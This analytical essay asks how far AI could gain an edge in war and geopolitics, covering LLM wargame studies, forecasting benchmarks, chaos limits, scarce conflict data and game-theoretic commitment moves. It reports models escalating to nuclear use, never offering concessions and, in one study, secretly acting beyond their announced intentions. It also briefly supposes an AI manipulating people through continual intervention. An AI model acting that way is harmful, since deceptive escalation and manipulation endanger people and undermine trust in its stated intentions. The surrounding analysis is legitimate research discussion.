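Several groups have tried language models as wargame players because people are expensive and, unlike the models, cannot play the same crisis a thousand times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), each of five models played all eight nations in a simulated world, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a whole run.

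Such results are hard to interpret without human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams in the same game. In how often they chose each of 21 actions, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. If anything, the more capable models were less like the experts.

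The simulated teams also argued much less than real ones. Their members made short speeches and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to disagree. Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the teams did. A model that responds so little to a description of someone's character could hardly simulate a particular foreign leader. The models tested are now several generations old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to produce better discussions.

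Newer models reason about their opponents in much more detail. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

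| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, so only Gemini chose such a war deliberately. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor gesture to complete surrender, but never made any. Real nuclear powers have fought and threatened one another since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, and they have often compromised. But Payne's study had no human players, and people might also have been reckless in a game that rewarded territory and had no real casualties.

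*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tendencies are stable. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Yet a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a single run of a crisis with a language model is weak evidence even of how that model tends to respond.

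None of these studies measured accuracy, because they had no real crisis to check their results against. Even models that agreed perfectly with human experts would have repeated any errors the experts made.

### Practising on a model that cannot predict

A model too inaccurate for forecasting can still be useful for practice. The racing drones learned in simulators that were wrong in detail, and Bell learned something from a scripted exercise. A model's value for training depends on whether its best strategy is also a good one in reality, and its fit to past data may not show this.

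Lanchester's square and linear laws can predict different winners for the same battle. Suppose Blue has 1,000 soldiers and faces two Red groups of 700, with all soldiers equally effective. Under the square law, Blue loses if it fights both groups at once, because 1,000² is less than 1,400². If it fights them one at a time, it beats the first with √(1,000² − 700²) ≈ 714 soldiers left and the second with about 141 left. Under the linear law, Blue loses either way, because even if it fights the groups separately, it has only 300 soldiers left to face the second. An AI trained on the square law would therefore learn to split the enemy and attack, while one trained on the linear law would learn to avoid the battle. Lucas and Turkes found that the two laws fit the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes about equally well, so those records don't show which strategy the AI should learn.

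People have learned false lessons from models too. Davis and Blumenthal describe officers who learned from wargames that certain regions were impassable, because the map averaged the terrain within each large hexagon, and that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre. Officers can check such lessons against experience and reading, but an AI that had only the game could not, and it would play often enough to find the game's faults. In Millennium Challenge's simulation, it would probably have discovered that Blue's missiles could not stop an air-launched attack and built its strategy around that. If it practised against the language models in Payne's games, it would learn that opponents never make concessions, and so might never learn to offer terms that a real government would accept.

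The best available remedy is to train an AI on many rival models at once, as the MonoRace team did when it varied its simulated drone's properties. An AI that had to win under both of Lanchester's laws, with good and bad troops and with unreliable allies, would be less likely to depend on any one model's mistakes. Armies can test things like radar ranges, fuel use and flight times often, so the models could use a narrow range of values for these and would probably include the true ones. But the range for an enemy's willingness to fight would have to be wide enough to cover both Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine in 2022, and a strategy that is safe across that whole range may be too cautious to give an AI much advantage.

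## How far ahead can a more intelligent player see?

Even an excellent model of war would help an AI only as far ahead as war is predictable. Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. An elaborate simulation of the atmosphere easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks with each further day until it does no better than the seasonal average. They see a similar pattern in macroeconomic forecasts. This is one reason they expect an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

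They also offer evidence about people. Dal Bó and colleagues compiled Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance test by occupation. The test has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
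| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the most intelligent 0.1 per cent of people. Companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

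The figures show that test scores alone don't decide who leads, but not that a much higher score would be useless. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on 12 independent traits, including intelligence, ambition and stamina, and leaders are three standard deviations above average on the total. Their expected score on each trait is then 3/√12, or about 0.87 standard deviations above average, which is close to the figure for the heads of large firms. If a leader gained five standard deviations in intelligence and the other traits stayed the same, their total would still rise by 5/√12 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations.

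Occupations also select people in different ways. Medical schools, for example, look mainly at grades, but voters don't. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm. The argument requires the opposite, because the heads of large firms presumably have to plan for more people and further ahead.

### Errors that double

The weather analogy is stronger than the Swedish data, because the theory of chaos explains why the weather is hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an error doubles at every step, that a forecaster knows the starting point to within ε, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

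n = log₂(Δ/ε) steps.

If ε is 1 metre and Δ is 1 kilometre, the forecast lasts about 10 steps. Instruments ten times as precise extend it to 13.3 steps, and each further tenfold improvement adds only another 3.3. Forecasting 100 steps ahead would require measuring the starting point to within a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to AI. After about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. Forecasters have extended their range at a roughly steady pace, probably because computing power has grown exponentially while the difficulty of forecasting increases exponentially with range. Some predictions are beyond even an unlimited intelligence, because quantum physics limits the precision of any measurement.

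The limit applies more to particular events than to general patterns. Forecasters can't predict the temperature in Stockholm on a given day next January, but they can predict that the month will be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the general patterns change unpredictably. War probably mixes all of these. The outcome of a skirmish may depend on where one shell lands, while the number of 18-year-olds a country will have in five years is mostly known already. Nobody has measured how fast errors double in a war, so the theory shows that a horizon could exist but not how far away it is.

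### Is the limit at the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think trained people, particularly in teams with simple automated tools, are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error no forecaster could remove because the outcome is partly random even given all the available information.

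The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this idea precise. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If the true chance, given the available information, is q, the expected score is

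q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and skill can reduce only the second. When q is 0.3, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who says 40 per cent expects 0.22, so more skill could lower that person's expected score by only 0.01.

But q depends on the information each forecaster has. Suppose a coup has a 50 per cent chance if a certain general is plotting and 10 per cent if he isn't, and he is equally likely to be plotting or not. A forecaster who can't tell whether he is plotting says 30 per cent and expects a score of 0.21. One who can tell, from reading the general's messages, says 50 per cent if he is plotting and 10 per cent if he isn't, and expects an average score of 0.17.

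The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who were consistently more accurate, and weighted averages of many people's forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts. Evolution also didn't select people for accurate probability forecasts. These points are good reason not to be sure that people have reached the limit, but they don't show that people are far from it. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting.

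### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events that have not happened yet. The "market" questions come from sites where people forecast or bet on events such as elections. A program generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 in October 2025, against 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5.

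The gap had almost closed by July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 AI entries did so in preliminary results on dataset questions. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecasters were still first overall that month, with 69.3 on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

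The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that companies enter many systems, and one may beat the human score by luck. If each of 20 entries had a 5 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

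ForecastBench also shows its entrants the current market price, which is hard to improve on. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore score well by staying close to a price set by a crowd of people. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models, and finds that superforecasters added far more information in the one round of human forecasts available. Specialised systems may do better. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes one from the hedge fund Bridgewater that was less accurate than the markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone.

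The forecasting site Metaculus tests this more directly. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the correct answer by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A score of 0 is a tie, and −20 means that the bots' probability was about 82 per cent of the professionals'.

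| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the bots and the professionals could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring tournament, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numerical ones (+3.47), though all these results come from small samples.

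Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human teams but not clearly passed them. But we would see the same results if AI were about to pass them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who treats the prediction as a test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), expected in July that the results would give a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The human benchmark is also changing, because top forecasters now use AI for research.

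*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) attributes the bots' success mainly to diligence. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks the bots' judgement is generally worse than people's, but an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage comes from having more information, which can reduce error that looked irreducible to everyone else.

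None of these results tests Barak and Edelman's claim over the time span they had in mind. The questions in the Metaculus spring tournament were about events within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. They were also about what would happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what would happen *if* a government took a certain action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters.

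Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that mobilise their armies may be more likely to be attacked soon afterwards, but only because they mobilise when they expect an attack. A government would want to know whether mobilising makes an attack more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI on questions of this kind using *Freeciv*, a strategy video game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. An AI that scores well in *Freeciv* may still not understand real countries well.

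### Steering instead of predicting

Readers of the forum LessWrong replied to Heninger and Johnson's essay that people cope with the weather by building roofs and carrying umbrellas as well as by forecasting it. A skilled pinball player can't predict the ball's path for the next minute, but keeps it in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. One reader argued that an AI asked for a plan would likewise choose one that didn't require predicting unpredictable events. The same reply applies equally to Barak and Edelman.

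Feedback can overcome even errors that double. If a vehicle is 1 centimetre off course and the deviation doubles every step, it is about 10 metres off after ten steps. But a driver who sees only one step ahead can stay within 2 centimetres of the course, however long the journey, by measuring the deviation to within 1 centimetre at each step and correcting it before it doubles.

In a conflict, steering might mean holding troops in reserve until the enemy's main attack is clear, or choosing a route that allows a retreat. A player can also make its surroundings more predictable, for instance by negotiating a treaty with inspections or destroying bridges the enemy might use. Barak and Edelman think AI will be strongest at short-term tasks, and steering breaks a long plan into a series of short-term tasks. Their argument therefore counts against schemes that depend on many correct predictions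 in a row, but much less against an AI that watches and keeps adjusting.

Steering fails when errors grow faster than the driver can correct them. If the driver can correct at most 5 centimetres per step and the remaining deviation then doubles, a deviation of 12 centimetres becomes 14, then 18, then 26. Some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, allow no correction. Steering also requires continued contact. One LessWrong reader suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening to manipulate someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break its influence.

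Another reader pointed out that opponents also influence the outcome, and that people who can observe and respond faster could cancel a cleverer player's efforts with much less intelligence. They can also make themselves deliberately unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin to choose a convoy's route. Someone defending a different view replied that people underestimate what intelligence can do because rivals of similar ability usually stop them, and a superhuman AI might have no such rival.

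A player who steers the game must also judge which positions are worth reaching in the short term. AlphaZero learned to do this in chess by playing 44 million games against itself.

### When small advantages add up

An AI may need only slightly better forecasts if it can use them often enough. Suppose it chooses correctly 52 per cent of the time in a series of independent decisions where a coin toss would be right half the time. The difference hardly matters for one decision, but over 100 decisions the AI has about a 62 per cent chance of being right more than half the time, and over 10,000 it is almost certain to be.

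Prediction markets come close to these conditions. Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it. Still, an AI that can bet on hundreds of markets a week doesn't need a large edge on any of them. The founder did not expect to repeat this return, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

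War includes many decisions of this kind, such as which vehicles to repair first, where to send fuel and which incoming drone to shoot at. They come up constantly and the results are soon known, so small advantages could add up to a large one. That advantage would shrink, as it did on Kalshi, if the enemy had a similar AI.

The advantage would add up much less if many decisions depended on the same mistake. An AI that misjudged an enemy's willingness to fight, as forecasters did with Ukraine in 2022, could get thousands of smaller decisions wrong for the same reason. The largest decisions are also too rare for good and bad luck to average out. A gambler with a slight edge can survive a long run of losses by staking 4 per cent of the money on each bet, but a government cannot split an invasion into many small bets.

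## How many real conflicts are there to learn from?

No simulator of war is accurate enough to offer practice like AlphaZero's 44 million games, so an AI would have to learn a good deal from real wars. Political scientists have been counting these for decades.

The Correlates of War Project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023), a widely used standard, counts a conflict as a war between states only if it involves sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 combatant deaths within twelve months. The project lists 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007, according to *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, 2016). The project's *Intra-State Wars Codebook* (2023) sets the same threshold for civil wars, of which there have been a few hundred over the same period.

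Lower thresholds produce more cases. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers occasions from 1816 to 2014 on which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Gibler, in *MID data*, notes that 84 attacks on shipping during the Iran–Iraq war make up almost 4 per cent of these disputes, which implies a total of a little over 2,100. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) starts in 1946 and, according to Our World in Data, counts conflicts with at least 25 deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most on record. Eight were between states, and 13 caused at least 1,000 deaths in battle.

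The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The count depends heavily on the definition. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* finds only 491 attempts since 1950 in another dataset, by Powell and Thyne, who count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

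| Type of conflict | Cases | AlphaZero's chess games per case | Time AlphaZero took to play as many games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1816–2007 | 95 | 463,000 | 0.07 seconds |
| Militarised disputes | about 2,100 | 21,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| Coups and attempts, 1945–2026 | 880 | 50,000 | 0.6 seconds |

The ratios rule out learning about war the way AlphaZero learned chess, but they don't show that learning from wars is hopeless. A war contains far more information than a game of chess, and an AI studying wars would already know a lot about people and machines, whereas AlphaZero started from random moves.

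### Why the usable number is smaller

Many of the cases are parts of the same conflict. If n cases belong together and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 84 attacks on shipping would be worth about two independent cases, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth only nine. Wars overlap too. In 2025 Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria and Lebanon as well as against Iran and the Houthis in Yemen, as the German broadcaster DW points out, and the result of one of these conflicts could easily affect the others.

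Old wars may also be poor guides to new ones. Fewer than half of the 95 wars happened after 1945, so most were fought before nuclear weapons existed, and many before aircraft or radio. Some lessons about morale or alliances may still apply, but it is hard to tell from the record which ones do.

Leaders also choose which conflicts to enter. Failed coup plotters risk prison, exile or death, so officers rarely try unless they expect to win. The success rate in Powell and Thyne's data, about half, therefore doesn't measure how likely a coup would be to succeed at a random time and place. Suppose that a coup would have a 50 per cent chance of success in 500 country-years and a 2 per cent chance in another 11,500. If officers act only when the chance is 50 per cent, about half of the recorded coups will succeed, although a coup in a randomly chosen country-year would succeed only 4 per cent of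 the time. Wars have the same problem, because a government that expects to lose will often make concessions before any fighting starts.

The records contain many mistakes. Reiter and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the 95 wars needed at least one basic fact corrected, such as who took part, who started it, who won or whether it was a war at all. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, allege thousands of errors in the data on disputes. They say, for example, that the dataset counts the clashes between Germany and Belgium in 1939–40 twice, and that it includes 19 disputes for which no source exists. Gibler and Miller publish a competing dataset and have argued with the project for years, but the project did change 74 disputes in 2007 after scholars had queried nearly 150.

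The data on how disputes ended are especially weak. According to Gibler and Miller, the researchers who added the disputes of 2002–2010 worked from news stories about how each one began and did not search for settlements. An AI trained on these records would be learning from an unreliable reward. The datasets also leave out most of what a strategist would want to know, including which options a government considered and what it knew when it chose.

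Even a perfect record would contain only what happened. Nobody can reset the First World War to find out how it would have gone if Germany had stayed out of Belgium.

### What a hundred wars can show

Suppose that attackers used a fast, risky strategy in 50 wars and a slow, cautious one in another 50. The fast strategy won 60 per cent of the time and the slow one 50 per cent. Even if chance alone decided which attackers used which strategy, the standard error of the difference would be

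√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.099,

or 9.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so it runs from a 9-point disadvantage for the fast strategy to a 29-point advantage. If the 100 wars were worth only 50 independent ones, the margin of error would grow from 19 points to 27.

Reducing the margin to 2 points would require data from about 9,400 wars, which would take 19,000 years to accumulate at the average rate since 1816. AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about seven seconds.

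A hundred wars are enough to reveal a very large effect. If one strategy won 90 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the interval for the difference would run from 34 to 66 points. But generals have probably noticed effects that large already, so finding them would give an AI little advantage. The best strategy also depends on the circumstances. Seven yes-or-no questions about a war, such as whether the defender has allies or the attacker controls the air, allow 128 combinations of answers, which is more than the number of wars on the list.

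### Predicting deaths from past deaths

Conflict forecasting gives some idea of how much researchers can learn from the record in practice. VIEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts deaths in armed conflict and has held two competitions for other teams. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries did worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change. Peaceful places usually stay peaceful and wars usually continue, but a strategist most needs to know about the exceptions. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* acknowledges that even sophisticated models still missed them.

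In the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They forecast monthly deaths for every country, for every square of a grid covering Africa and the Middle East, or for both. The squares are about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October, and then forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which had not happened yet.

Each forecast gave probabilities for different numbers of deaths. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

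CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number of deaths, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 100. The score is 0.1² × 100 = 1 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 100 = 81 if 100 people do. A forecaster who was certain of no deaths would score 0 and 100 in the same two cases. The cautious forecast therefore has a lower, and so better, average score whenever the true chance of the 100 deaths is above 5 per cent.

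Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with several simple baselines. For countries, always predicting zero scored 56.8 on average over the six years, and assuming the latest known month would repeat, with some random variation, scored 158.2. The best baseline, Conflictology, treats the death tolls of a country's last 12 known months as equally likely outcomes, and it scored 49.4. In February 2025, more than halfway through the live test, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every entry for both countries and grid squares.

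A team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich later finished first among the entries for grid squares. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method, which uses one group of decision trees to estimate the chance of any deaths and another to estimate how many. The table compares the team's main model with the baseline that turned out best in each year. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known in advance which baseline to use.

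| Year | Average deaths per square per month | Best baseline's CRPS | Model's CRPS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.14 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.12 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.13 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.94 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.14 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 3.9% |

The model's lead almost disappeared in 2021 and 2022, when deaths rose steeply, probably because of the war in Ethiopia. The percentages understate its skill somewhat, because fewer than 0.4 per cent of the monthly records contain any deaths and a few very deadly months dominate the average score. In simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues, small differences in CRPS reflected sizeable differences in forecast quality.

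Their model was better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it gave a more than 99 per cent chance that nobody would die, but significant violence followed. According to the United Nations site ReliefWeb, VIEWS's own system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. A list of the previous year's deadliest countries might have done nearly as well.

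Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness comes from missing data, such as leaders' motives. An AI with better information might therefore do much better than these models, which rely heavily on the history of violence in each place. It would still have only a small number of real conflicts from which to learn which action to take.

### Finding more experience

One war contains thousands of decisions, and an army that uses drones can record the result of every strike. How much an AI could learn from these records depends on the question. If the outcomes of 10,000 decisions from a single war have a correlation of 0.001, they provide as much information as about 900 independent cases, but with a correlation of 0.1 they provide only as much as about ten. Whether a drone hits its target depends mostly on details that differ from one strike to the next, so the correlation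 may be low and an AI could learn a lot. Whether the enemy's population will keep supporting the war is nearly the same question throughout, so an AI may learn little more from 10,000 observations of it than from one.

Detailed records would also come mainly from a few wars. Uppsala University attributes about 62 per cent of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. An AI trained on recent combat would learn mostly about that war and might do badly in a naval war over Taiwan.

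Business, litigation, elections and cyber operations provide many more cases. People in these fields also bluff, form alliances and exploit their opponents' mistakes. But these cases are less useful for understanding violent conflict, because a company can usually rely on a court to enforce a contract and a candidate who loses an election can normally run again, while a government negotiating a ceasefire may have neither protection. Lawsuits also have a selection problem like that of coups, since the parties tend to settle when they agree about who would win.

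Cyber operations are the part of modern war most like a game, because an attacker can copy the target's software and practise on it. Skill at breaking into the copy should transfer well to the real network, but an AI with that skill still would not know whether the victim would respond with missiles.

Histories and memoirs contain much more about each war than a line in a dataset does, including the plans that leaders rejected and why. They also explain causes. A language model can learn by reading that tanks stop when they run out of fuel, along with thousands of similar facts, without needing a hundred examples of each. But the books describe the same small set of wars, often from the point of view of the people who won or survived them. Historians' theories about why one side won are hard to test on 95 cases. Military experts had access to these books and still misjudged the war in Ukraine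 in 2022.

AI systems already in use could supply a newer kind of experience. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, several times the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training, and asks how efficient a learner would have to be to learn something useful from them. Conversations have a big advantage over historical records because a company can give similar users different replies at random and compare what they do next. This avoids the selection problem and comes close to showing what would have happened after a different choice. An AI could learn a lot about persuasion and negotiation this way. The main doubt is whether lessons from people asking for help with their work would apply to a president who suspects that the AI is an enemy.

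Future systems may also need fewer examples, as the AI Futures Project argues by pointing to how people learn to drive. The project extends the argument to society, noting that some people have advanced social science by reading history, talking to others and, in a few cases, running experiments. It adds that some people learn orders of magnitude more efficiently than others.

This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would need millions of wars, but a better learner cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the record itself. In the example of the two strategies, the 19-point margin of error comes from luck in the outcomes of 100 wars, so it would be the same for any learner that had only those outcomes. If an AI's general knowledge had already narrowed its estimate of the fast strategy's advantage to within 10 points either way, perfect use of the 100 wars would narrow it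 only to about 9. Nearly all of the AI's skill would therefore have to come from what it had learned elsewhere.

A learner driver is in a similar position but gets much better feedback. Drivers who turn the wheel too far see the result within a second and can correct it, and they can do this hundreds of times in an hour. A leader who misjudges an enemy may find out only after a year of fighting, and may never have another war to apply the lesson in. But human leaders all face this problem, so to outperform them an AI would only have to learn more than they do from the same few wars.

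## What happens when players can change the rules?

An AI that had learned everything it could from past wars might still face an enemy who does something new. A chess opponent can only make moves that the rules already allow. In war and politics, a player may make a move that the other side's model leaves out, change the other side's options or payoffs, or change the institutions that set the rules. Some of these are much easier to simulate than others.

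### Changing the payoffs

A player can sometimes gain by making some of its own options worse. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer first signs an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it. If the seller knows this and would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it for $16,000.

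The same thing can happen in war. Suppose a defender holds a town and can retreat only across a bridge. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to hold the town or withdraw. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker stays back | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds | 4, 0 | −1, −2 |
| Defender withdraws | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

If the attacker attacks, the defender will withdraw, because withdrawing gives it 1 and holding gives it −1. If the attacker stays back, the defender will hold. The attacker therefore gets 3 by attacking and 0 by staying back, so it attacks and the defender gets 1.

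Suppose the defender first blows up the bridge in full view of the attacker, which lowers the defender's payoff from any withdrawal by 3. Withdrawing under attack is then worth −2 to the defender, so the defender would fight. The attacker would get −2 from attacking and 0 from staying back, so it stays back and the defender gets 4. The defender is better off even though the explosion lowered two of its payoffs and raised none.

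In this game, the explosion must lower the defender's payoff from withdrawing by more than 2. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the defender would still withdraw under attack and would get 0 instead of 1. The attacker also has to find out about the bridge before attacking, because one who attacks without knowing gets −2 and leaves the defender with −1.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes moves that "irreversibly change the game itself" by altering the payoffs, the order of choices or what the players know. Union leaders do this when they stir up their members before wage talks and, as a result, cannot accept a low offer.

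If a simulator's designers include such moves, a program would soon learn through self-play to blow up the bridge. But a program that practised only on the game in the table would learn that the town always falls.

### Moves the other side has left out

In the earlier poker example, Ben didn't know which hand Ann held, but he knew which hands were possible. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) points out that the standard methods for handling hidden information assume that players are aware of every possible move. A player can't assign a probability to a move they have never thought of.

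Peter Bennett proposed "hypergames" in 1977 to describe conflicts in which each side plays the game it believes it is in. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as H = (N, {G_i}), where N is the set of players and G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i) is the game as player i sees it. N_i is who is playing, A_i is what each of them can do and R_i is how each ranks the outcomes. Player i may be wrong about any of these. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) notes that a player may therefore think an opponent irrational when the opponent is choosing sensibly in a different game.

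Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. With the usual scoring, that player should always choose paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. A rival who realises this can play scissors and win every round, for an average payoff of 1. The equilibrium strategy for the full game, which chooses among rock, paper and scissors at random, would average 0 against constant paper because it would win, draw and lose equally often. So a program that had only learned the equilibrium would gain nothing from its opponent's ignorance. To exploit it, the program would have to work out that the opponent didn't know about scissors.

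The advantage of adding a new move, such as scissors, may last only one round, because the opponent then knows about it. In a war, though, one round may be enough, because the losing country may not be able to fight again.

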